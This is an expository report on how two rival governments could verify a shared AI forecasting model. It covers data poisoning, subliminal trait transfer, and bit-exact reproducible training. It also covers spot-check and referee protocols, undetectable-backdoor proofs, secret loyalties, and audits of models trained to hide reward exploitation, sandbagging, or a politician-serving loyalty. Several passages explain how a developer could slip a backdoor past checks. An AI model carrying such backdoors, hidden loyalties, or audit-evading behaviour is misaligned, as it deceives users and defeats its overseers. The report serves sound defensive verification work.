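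A general slant seems to need more text than a backdoor and to wear off more easily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text that included passages favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these passages made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a model trained without them. After both models received ordinary assistant training, the figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. In a trillion-token collection, 0.1 per cent is a billion tokens, more than 2,000 times the amount in the backdoor calculation.

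These models had at most 1.3 billion weights, so the slant might fade differently in a larger model. Still, the two experiments suggest that A and B should worry more about a few hundred planted documents than about a modest excess of one side's newspapers. Training on forecasts with known outcomes should correct some of the remaining slant, but it would not remove a backdoor if the trigger never appeared during that training.

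### Screening for planted text

Someone other than A or B could also tamper with the training data. Graf and colleagues simulated strangers adding text to web pages through reader comments, then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, a large public dataset. They estimated that text added to a random page has a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the finished dataset. Across the whole web, that would still affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. A government that approves a newspaper's website may therefore also be approving comments written by its readers, or by people posing as readers.

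Graf and colleagues suggested three remedies: separating comments from articles before filtering, flagging pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what people have added. All three depend on good provenance records, and A and B could write these remedies into the agreed filters.

Looking for suspicious content works less well. In one test in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 ordinary ones and had three detection programs flag the most unusual 2 per cent. Most versions of the programs found none of the planted examples, which read like normal text on the same subject. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also found that poisoned data can survive screening of a whole dataset.

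Graf and colleagues warned that when developers publish their sources and filters, an attacker can test text against them in advance, though nobody has measured how much this helps. A and B can reduce this risk by freezing the raw files before they choose the filters. Better still, they can take most of their text from archives that predate the project, because nobody could have written that text to influence this particular forecaster. The archives would still contain older propaganda, and the model would need other sources for recent events.

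### Starting from someone else's model

Few developers train a forecaster from scratch. OpenForecaster-8B, a small model with published code and questions, started as Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenForecaster's developers can account for the roughly 50,000 questions they added, but not for the trillions of tokens Alibaba had already trained the model on. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that companies that publish only a model's weights often reveal little about its training data beyond the number of tokens.

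If the starting model contains a backdoor, even a perfect record of the later training will not show it. B could search the finished model for planted behaviour but might miss some. A complete record would therefore have to trace every earlier model back to the data it was trained on, including any model that supplied training examples.

That last requirement matters because models can pass on traits through text that looks harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. They told a model to love a politician, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the properly formatted lists and trained a fresh copy of the same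 model on 10,000 of them. In the version with Donald Trump, the new copy of Qwen2.5 named him in about 78 per cent of its answers when asked for a favourite, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a copy trained on ordinary number lists.

A reader could not have spotted the preference in the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple program to separate one set of lists from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing. Preferences for politicians generally passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, which is a concern for a system that will forecast what politicians do. But the French model Ministral showed almost no effect.

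Other research suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on instead. Van der Weijden and colleagues had used LoRA throughout. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one setting, a model with a hidden preference for wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 13 per cent without those instructions. The figure before training was 9 per cent.

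A hidden preference that depends on particular standing instructions is still a problem for A and B because they plan to use the same instructions for every forecast. They can lower the risk by adjusting all the weights and generating examples with an unrelated model. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits pass most consistently between models with a common ancestor, but they have also passed between unrelated models when the examples covered many subjects. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found early signs that auditors could detect some of these traits by examining how the data would change a model's weights.

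Synthetic text, which is text written by a model, is hard to avoid altogether. OpenForecaster's developers, for example, used language models to write their questions. The joint record should mark every synthetic file and list the hash, instructions and settings of the model that wrote it. Each government could also generate half of the examples with its own model. Using a model to rewrite suspect text is a poor substitute for screening, because about two-thirds of the slanted claims survived rewriting in Graf and colleagues' tests.

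### The news a forecaster reads

A forecaster trained on sound data can still be misled by what it finds when it searches for new evidence before answering, and the training record does not cover that evidence. An attacker who wants to change one forecast may find it easier to plant a news story than to corrupt a model. The Pravda network, for instance, is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, and researchers suspect that their operators publish partly for AI systems to read. Such sites are likely to matter most on obscure subjects, where a search finds little else.

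Repeated copies of one report can distort a forecast as much as a single convincing lie. Suppose a model puts the chance of war at 10 per cent, and a report of troop movements should double the odds, raising the chance to 18 per cent. If three websites carry the same report and the model treats each copy as independent evidence, it doubles the odds three times and arrives at 47 per cent.

The remedy is to freeze the news before the model reads it. Chandak and colleagues already used monthly snapshots of news sites to keep later information out of their training questions. A and B could adapt the method as follows:

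1. At an agreed hour, each side separately downloads the same list of sites.
2. Software strips out advertisements and menus, and the two sides compare hashes of the remaining text.
3. Where the texts differ, they keep both versions and mark the difference, since a website can show different pages to visitors from different countries.
4. Software groups copies of the same story so that the model can count them as one report.
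5. Both sides store the collection and publish its Merkle root, and the forecaster may search nothing else.

The search program needs its own hash. Many such programs use a second model to turn each document into a list of numbers, then look for documents whose numbers resemble those of the question. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if an operator updates the second model without rebuilding the index, the search results get worse and no error message appears. A could use the same method to change which articles the forecaster finds without altering any article.

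Freezing the collection lets either government remove a source and run the forecast again. If removing one website lowers the forecast from 15 to 6 per cent, that site had nearly tripled the odds, and officials should find out who runs it. When A and B disagree about which news agency to believe, they can publish one forecast from A's nominated sources, one from B's and one from both together.

The snapshot will always be somewhat out of date. Monthly snapshots are fine for estimating next year's risk of an AI accident, but they are too old to be useful in a border crisis that changes by the hour. A and B could take a snapshot every hour during a crisis, but they would have less time to notice planted stories.

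### Olmo and Apertus as starting points

Two families of fully open models come closest to what A and B need. One is Olmo, from Ai2, an American non-profit research institute. The other is Apertus, from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

| | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| First release | November 2025 | September 2025 |
| Sizes, in weights | 7 billion and 32 billion | 8 billion and 70 billion |
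| Main training text | 5.9 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| How to get the data | Download the published dataset | Rebuild it from public datasets with published scripts |
| Also published | Code, intermediate versions of the model, training logs | Code, intermediate versions of the model, planted test documents |
| Newer release | Olmo 3.1 Think (December 2025), 32 billion weights | Apertus 1.5 (July 2026), same two sizes |

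Olmo's data are easier to check because Ai2 (2025) released all of Dolma 3, the dataset it used. But names and sizes are not enough to identify a dataset. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links the 32-billion-parameter model to a version labelled 5.5 trillion tokens, while Ai2 gives the size of Dolma 3 as 5.9 trillion. A and B would therefore need to record the hash of the exact version.

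Rebuilding the Apertus data depends on other organisations keeping their datasets online and unchanged, so A and B should make their own copies early. In return they would get a model with much more foreign-language text. About 40 per cent of its training data is not in English, and Russian and Mandarin each account for about 13 per cent of the documents in its main multilingual source. Its Swiss origin may also help, as IIASA's location in Austria did during the Cold War. AI Singapore, a national research programme, chose Apertus for one of its own models partly because it could find out exactly what data the developers had used, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

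Apertus's training data also contains text that its developers planted and then published. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe false facts about Pokémon and a phrase meant to make the model answer in German. They wanted to learn whether such harmless behaviours last through later training. A and B could use the published examples to test their own screening programs, since a program that misses them will probably miss secret ones too. They could also retrain the model without those documents.

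Apertus and Olmo 3 both now have successors. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5 as adding image input, step-by-step reasoning and support for longer texts. That makes it the better starting point for a forecaster that has to read many articles, once A and B have checked the data behind the new abilities. Olmo 3.1 Think uses the same base model as the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Ai2 released training software for larger models of a different design in October 2026, but researchers were still building on the smallest Olmo 3 model in November, as in *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026).

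If A and B built one forecaster on each family, the two would not be fully independent, because both families draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, and all of the main English web datasets behind Apertus come from it too. Text that someone planted widely enough on the web could therefore reach both models. For a more independent comparison, A and B would have to train one of them mainly on other material, such as licensed newspaper archives, books and official records.

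## Repeating the training to check the model

Even if A and B agree on every file of training data, B still has to confirm that A trained its model on those files and nothing else. B can repeat the training and compare hashes of the weights, but with most models the hashes would differ even if A had been honest.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

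Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order and rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.390625, but adding the 0.2 before the 13.16 gives 23.375.

Training consists largely of long sums, and AI chips save time by splitting each sum among many small processors. One chip might add 4,096 numbers as 32 groups of 128 and then add up the subtotals. A chip with fewer processors might use 16 groups of 256, so it rounds at different points and can get a different total. Spreading the work over four chips instead of two also changes the groups. Some software adds each subtotal to the running total as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition depends on tiny delays and can change between two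 runs on the same machine.

Order is the main problem but not the only one. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that some machines calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. An Nvidia chip and an Apple chip also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

These differences start in the last digit, but they grow because each training step begins with the weights from the previous step. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips, using 4-bit numbers and the chip makers' own software for the main calculations. The training loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, differed between the two makes of chip starting at the first step. The typical gap was 0.75 per cent and the largest was 13 per cent.

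Several teams since 2024 have trained models in a way that repeats exactly, so there is no fundamental limit that prevents it. Most developers' training runs still don't repeat exactly, and Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that training is "inherently non-reproducible". On their view, a mismatch between A's hash and B's proves nothing, because rounding could explain it as well as tampering could.

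### Training that repeats exactly

Repeating a run on identical machines is easier, and AI companies have their own reason to do it, because bugs are much easier to find when nothing else changes between runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the usual way to make runs repeat exactly in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each part of the chip stores its subtotal separately, and the software then adds the subtotals in a fixed order. DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead". ByteDance compares training runs bit by bit with a tool described in *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues), and treats the first mismatch as strong evidence of an error.

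Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic computation vary widely. *DASH* (2026) reports that a deterministic mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9 per cent, while Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2 per cent for Nvidia's training software.

Rival governments need to be able to repeat the training exactly on different machines, because B may be unable to buy the chips A used, or may not trust them. Srivastava and colleagues did this in 2024 by calculating with 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after each operation. Two chips then nearly always produce the same rounded number. Occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. To handle this, the trainer logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The weights matched exactly across three types of Nvidia chip.

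The log gives A a little room to cheat. If A knows which chip B will use and there are 20 close cases, A can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that A could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, since all of those models still come from the agreed data and recipe.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removed that freedom by making every chip add in the same order. The software can still spread work across the chip, because entries in a table of results do not affect one another and only the additions within each entry have to follow the fixed order. It worked with only one chip on each side, too few to train a large model.

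Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since extended the method to a whole cluster. It trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 chips over 29.5 days. The chips combine their results in a fixed order, and the order of the training text does not depend on the number of chips. Anyone can repeat a step of the training on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get the same hash. The training ran about five times slower than it would have with standard software.

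CertiSum instead avoids rounding in the sums. The 4-bit numbers it uses are small multiples of a common unit, so a chip can add their products as whole numbers. As long as the total fits into the 24 binary digits the chip keeps, there is no rounding and the order of addition doesn't matter. The software quickly checks whether a total is certain to fit and, if not, uses a slower exact method. The weights on AMD and Nvidia chips matched bit for bit.

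| Method | Largest model trained | Machines that matched | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding (2024) | 117 million weights | Three types of Nvidia chip | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Fixed order, one chip (2025) | 1 billion weights | Different Nvidia chips | 67% on a fast chip, 374% on a slow one |
| Fixed order, whole cluster (2026) | 1.6 billion weights | Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | About 400% |
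| Exact sums (2026) | 8 billion weights, for 200 steps | AMD and Nvidia | 12–60% with large inputs |

The teams measured the extra time against different baselines, so the last column is only a rough comparison. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem", and these results support that claim for small models. OPEN-1B is too weak to make useful forecasts, partly because Gensyn could afford to train it on only a tenth of the text used for a comparable Olmo model. Neither OPEN-1B nor CertiSum covers Huawei's AI chips, which a Chinese government cut off from Nvidia would probably want to use.

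Even if B repeats the training exactly, A can still influence the result through its choice of random seed. A could train a small model with a hundred different seeds and submit the one whose forecasts best suit A, and B's repeat would match perfectly. The two governments should therefore choose the seed together, by adding two long secret numbers that they exchange in the same way as their sealed forecasts. The seed should also determine the starting weights, so that A can't begin with weights that already contain a backdoor.

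### Repeating the whole run, or parts of it

If B repeats the whole run and gets the same final hash, B knows that the agreed code and data produced the weights. Any poisoned text in the agreed data would affect both copies in the same way, so repeating the run would not reveal it.

B can share the work with others. Gensyn published a hash for each of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, and every 100 steps it also published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. Universities in several countries could each repeat some of the stretches between checkpoints. If every stretch starts from the hash where the previous one ended, together they cover the whole run. A typical step took 48 chips 28 seconds, so one H100 should need roughly 20 minutes per step.

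When even a shared repeat is too expensive, B can check a random sample. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a training transcript, which records the data, settings and checkpoints of a run. They would at first hand over only hashes of it. A and B could use such a transcript as follows:

1. A divides the run into 1,000 segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each.
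2. A publishes the Merkle root of all the checkpoints and of the data each segment used.
3. The two governments then draw segments at random, in the same way as they chose the seed.
4. For each segment drawn, A hands over the starting checkpoint and the data, and B repeats the segment and compares hashes.

A has to publish the root before the draw. Otherwise it could wait to see which segments B would check and falsify only the others. If a share *s* of the segments is false and B checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

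1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for its system of spot checks. For a run of 1,000 segments, the formula gives the results below, which are adjusted slightly because B would not check the same segment twice.

| False segments | Chance of catching one with 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | About 260 |
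| 100 | 99.5% | 29 |

Spot checks therefore work well against a developer who skipped much of the training, but badly against one who falsified a single segment, which may be all A needs to do. After segment 699, A could train the weights on planted documents for as long as it liked and report the result as the end of segment 700, and every later segment would still repeat perfectly.

B can improve its odds by always checking the last few segments, where a backdoor has the least time to fade, and the segments where the weights changed most. If A spread its secret training over 100 segments to keep each change small, B would almost certainly find one of them with 50 random checks. But a backdoor might need only a small change to the weights, so the segment that contains it may not stand out.

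Nguyen and colleagues also tried to check a training run without repeating any of it, by looking for unusual statistics in its record. On very small networks, with at most 500,000 weights, faked records that replayed genuine statistics looked no more unusual than honest ones, but repeating segments of the training did catch them.

B must also read the training code before repeating the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a trick in which the supposed training program overwrites the weights with values that the developer calculated earlier and hid in the "data". B would then get exactly the same weights as A, even though the program had done no training.

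The other difficulty is secrecy, because A has to reveal a nearly complete model and some of its data for B to repeat a segment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest repeating declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, but they call such a facility "a tall order". A and B do not need such a facility if the forecaster's data and weights are published.

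### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Suppose B repeats the whole run and gets a different hash. B accuses A of cheating, and A replies that B made a mistake or is lying. A neutral laboratory could settle the dispute by training the model a third time, but few neutral laboratories have enough chips.

Verde lets a referee with one ordinary machine decide. In a run of a million steps, the procedure would go like this:

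1. Each side sends the referee a hash for every 10,000 steps. The hashes agree at step 340,000 and differ at step 350,000.
2. Each side repeats those 10,000 steps and sends a hash for every 100. The hashes now agree at step 346,200 and differ at step 346,300.
3. Each side repeats those 100 steps and sends a hash for each. The first difference is at step 346,217.
4. For that step, each side lists every operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, with hashes of what went in and what came out.
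5. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists disagree. If the inputs are the same and the outputs differ, the referee repeats that operation and sees who was wrong.

Each side repeats 10,100 steps, about 1 per cent of the training. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes. If the lists disagree about an input, the referee asks both sides for a Merkle proof that the input came from the last state they agreed on. Only the honest side can supply one, so the referee doesn't have to calculate anything.

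This protects A as well as B, since a false accusation would fail at the last step. Several laboratories could repeat the disputed operation, so neither government would have to trust a single referee. But the procedure begins only after someone has repeated the run and found a difference. It also requires exact arithmetic, because with ordinary software the two sides would disagree at the first step and the referee would find only a rounding difference.

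### Checks that accept a close match

Most existing models come from training runs that nobody can repeat exactly, so researchers have also designed checks that allow for small differences. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data used between them. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the run if the resulting weights are close enough to the developer's.

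One sensible measure of closeness is the gap between the two results divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and B's repeat ends 0.1 units from A's checkpoint, the error is 1 per cent. The verifier has to accept errors up to some limit, so a cheat can forge a record that stays within it. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged records that passed, and Nguyen and colleagues say that forging a record can take less work than honest training. Verifiers using the original method choose the segments with the largest changes, so a forger also knows which segments will be checked.

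*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a stronger version, called proof-of-training-data. It repeats a few segments, which takes a lot of computing, and applies less demanding tests to all of them. One test relies on a model's tendency to be unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. If A says that segment 700 used a certain set of court records, the checkpoint at the end of that segment should predict those records a little better than similar ones it has not seen. B can test this by running the model, without repeating any training.

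Srivastava and colleagues report that the method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but note that models may not always memorise recent text in this way. Donaghy and colleagues add that the method could miss a backdoor, since a few planted documents are enough to create one. The method gives B reasonable evidence that A used the declared data, but much weaker evidence that A used nothing else. A and B might still use it on a model that one of them trained before any agreement.

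### Proving the training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and reveals nothing else about it. In principle, A could use one to prove that it had followed the agreed recipe without revealing its data or weights, and B could check the proof on a laptop. This would be better than any kind of repetition if producing the proof didn't take so much computation.

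*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, one of the leading systems, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take more than two years to prove, and its model is about 160 times as large as that network. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself.

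Proofs are more practical for a small amount of extra training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds when the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four days. A and B could start from an open model that both had checked, and A could then prove how it had trained the add-on without showing B the private examples it used.

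Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score instead of its training, which avoids the computation that proving the training would require. A publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. B then chooses the test questions, and A proves what score those weights achieve. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main parts of the proof took 131 seconds. The proof would assure B that the score was genuine without showing how A had trained the model, and the test could still miss a backdoor.

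### What it would cost

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the smaller Apertus model, therefore needs

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in Gensyn's tests standard software on one machine reached about 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the run would take one chip 500,000 hours and cost $1 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, closer to what a leading company might use to train a model, would cost about 700 times as much.

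| What B or A does | 8-billion-weight model | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full repeat at ordinary speed | $1 million | $700 million |
| Full repeat, bit-exact and 60% slower | $1.6 million | $1.1 billion |
| Full repeat, bit-exact and five times slower | $5 million | $3.5 billion |
| 50 of 1,000 segments, 60% slower | $80,000 | $56 million |
| Zero-knowledge proof at 10,000 times the cost | $10 billion | $7 trillion |

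The first run has to use the same slow arithmetic, so A's training costs rise too. If both runs take five times as long, training and checking the small model costs $10 million in total, compared with $1 million for ordinary training without a check.

Either government could easily afford that. The larger run would be harder to repeat, and the supply of chips may be a bigger obstacle than money. Even at ordinary speed, a full repeat would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five months, and a government under export controls might not have that many to spare.

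A and B therefore have a strong reason to accept a small model's lower accuracy, because they can afford to repeat its whole training run instead of relying on a sample.

### When both sides use the same tampered software

Exact repetition also can't detect software that secretly alters the weights if A and B both use it, because the software will alter them in the same way on both sides and the hashes will match.

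Reading the source code may not reveal the problem. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into instructions for a chip, with two hidden additions. The first inserted a secret password whenever the compiler translated the program that checks users' passwords. The second inserted both additions whenever it translated a new version of the compiler. The attacker could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the code would find nothing wrong, but the altered compiler would still insert both additions into every new version it translated.

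A tampered compiler could likewise recognise a training program and add instructions that change the weights. Nobody could rule this out by reading all the software involved. Cesarano and Monperrus counted about 392 million lines of code in a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and the packages they depend on. Some of the software isn't open, including the Nvidia library that many training programs use for their main calculations and Gensyn's library for exact arithmetic. Early in 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool, by getting into the system that builds its releases and publishing a version that stole passwords and keys.

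The remedy is to build the software with two independent toolchains, meaning two sets of compilers and related tools with different origins. To check a suspect compiler, B can do the following:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
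3. Have the suspect compiler translate its own source code, and compare the two results.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the results should be identical, because both come from compilers that follow the same source code. If it carries Thompson's trick, the hidden additions will appear in only one of the results. An attacker would have to plant the same trick in both toolchains to escape detection. The test works only if the compilers always produce the same output from the same input, which is much easier to arrange than exactly repeatable training.

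A and B can apply the same idea to the training itself. Each would build the software with its own toolchain and preferably run it on chips from a different maker than the other's. They could also each write their own programs for the core arithmetic from a shared specification. Exact sums, as in CertiSum, are well suited to this because each sum has only one correct answer, and two programs can produce it without sharing any code. If A's compiler altered the weights, B's hash would differ, and the two governments could trace the difference to a single operation.

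## Searching the finished model for hidden behaviour

Even if B repeats A's whole training run and gets the same hash, any fault in the agreed data or recipe will affect both copies of the model. A few hundred planted documents may have passed the screening, or both sides may have approved a set of training examples without noticing its effect.

The last stage of training deserves particular suspicion. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then turn it into an assistant by training it on a much smaller set of example answers and ratings, a stage called post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models from American, French and Chinese developers before and after post-training. They described clashes between two countries, such as the shooting down of an intruding aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably.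 Post-training made three of the four Chinese models more favourable to China and all three Western models less favourable to it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, went from close to neutral on China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1.

These questions measured blame rather than forecasts, and the earlier versions may have had leanings they did not detect. But the result suggests that a balanced collection of text is not enough, and that A and B should go through the post-training examples line by line.

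B's inspectors would look for backdoors and for bias in forecasts about one country. They would also look for aims that nobody intended. For example, a model trained to score well might learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring, or to favour forecasts that help bring about the events they predict.

The model could also have a secret loyalty, a threat that Kwon and colleagues describe in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of one party, such as a government or a company executive, without its users or auditors knowing. An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor decides in advance what the model will do, whereas this kind of model can do whatever helps its beneficiary at the time. It might understate the danger from A's AI system one day and exaggerate the weakness of B's missile defences the next. Kwon and colleagues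 mention a leading model already in public use that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

### Backdoors that no inspector could find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can hide some backdoors from every practical inspection. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to build a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can then get any application approved by changing a few digits in it, and the bank cannot tell that the model has this backdoor.

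A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no program that runs in a practical amount of time can tell a model with the backdoor from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The proofs, like most modern cryptography, assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for computers to solve.

One of their methods works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The developer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. In a model that judges loan applications, for example, a valid signature in the last digits of an application reverses the decision. An inspector who can only submit inputs and see the outputs would have to forge a signature to notice anything. In a simplified version with one valid 128-bit code for each application, a random guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. Someone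 who could read the weights might still find the added check.

Their other method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The developer follows the training recipe and rigs only the random numbers it starts from. These numbers look like any others to anyone without the key. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and a method called random Fourier features, both far simpler than a language model.

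*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to larger networks, provided the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can work out how. The version for language models also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and A and B could refuse any model whose recipe includes obfuscation.

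An agreed recipe rules out most of the ways of planting hidden behaviour that these proofs rely on. Goldwasser and colleagues list drawing the random numbers jointly as one remedy, and A and B already do this by choosing the seed together. A signature check added after training would change the model's hash, and B could look for one in the training code before repeating the run. Hidden behaviour could still come from the training data.

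Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that data poisoning cannot install a backdoor that resists reconstruction if the attacker can influence the model only through the answers attached to training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, and B can learn the same rule by running the same training on equally many examples. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the training cannot install the backdoor. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

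However, B would need examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof does not show how to get them. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the training text to suit a secret key. So the 2022 theorem does not prove that a backdoor in A and B's forecaster would be impossible to find, but an ordinary backdoor can still be very hard to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove backdoors without first detecting them, and compares this to washing hands without checking for germs.

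Their idea is easiest to see in arithmetic. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and someone has planted a wrong answer for 37 + 25. A user who wants that sum can pick a random number, say 58, and ask three other questions:

1. 37 + 58 gives 95.
2. 25 − 58 gives −33, which the program reports as 67 (100 − 33).
3. 95 + 67 gives 162, which the program reports as 62.

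The user gets the correct answer without ever asking the question that has the planted answer. Repeating this several times with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is wrong on 15 per cent of its inputs.

The proofs apply only where the true answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear or polynomial formula or a short decision tree. Nobody knows how to split "Will A's system escape?" into random questions whose answers add up to the original answer, so A and B cannot yet use the method on their forecaster.

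They can try a rougher version, in which each side's software rewords the question and evidence in fifty ways and replaces the official name of A's system with "System 1". If the trigger is an odd phrase in that name, replacing the name will remove it. A forecast that jumps from 2 to 12 per cent when the name disappears would be strong evidence of a backdoor. But a trigger that depends on meaning, such as any description of a system with A's technical features, would survive the rewording. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied a similar defence, which adds random noise to the input, and warned that an attacker who knows the type of noise in advance can design a backdoor to withstand it.

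### What auditors have found in practice

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without knowing about this objective, and three of them found it. The paper contrasts this with another exercise from 2025, in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

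Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each version not to disclose it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

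The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied texts, which the audited model then continued without the usual chat format. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. For the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was only 22 per cent. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one would probably find more. But the researchers had planted each behaviour with brief extra training, which may make it easier to find than one that developed gradually.

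In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a case closer to A and B's problem. They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to serve one politician. If a user showed extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did so in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about other politicians.

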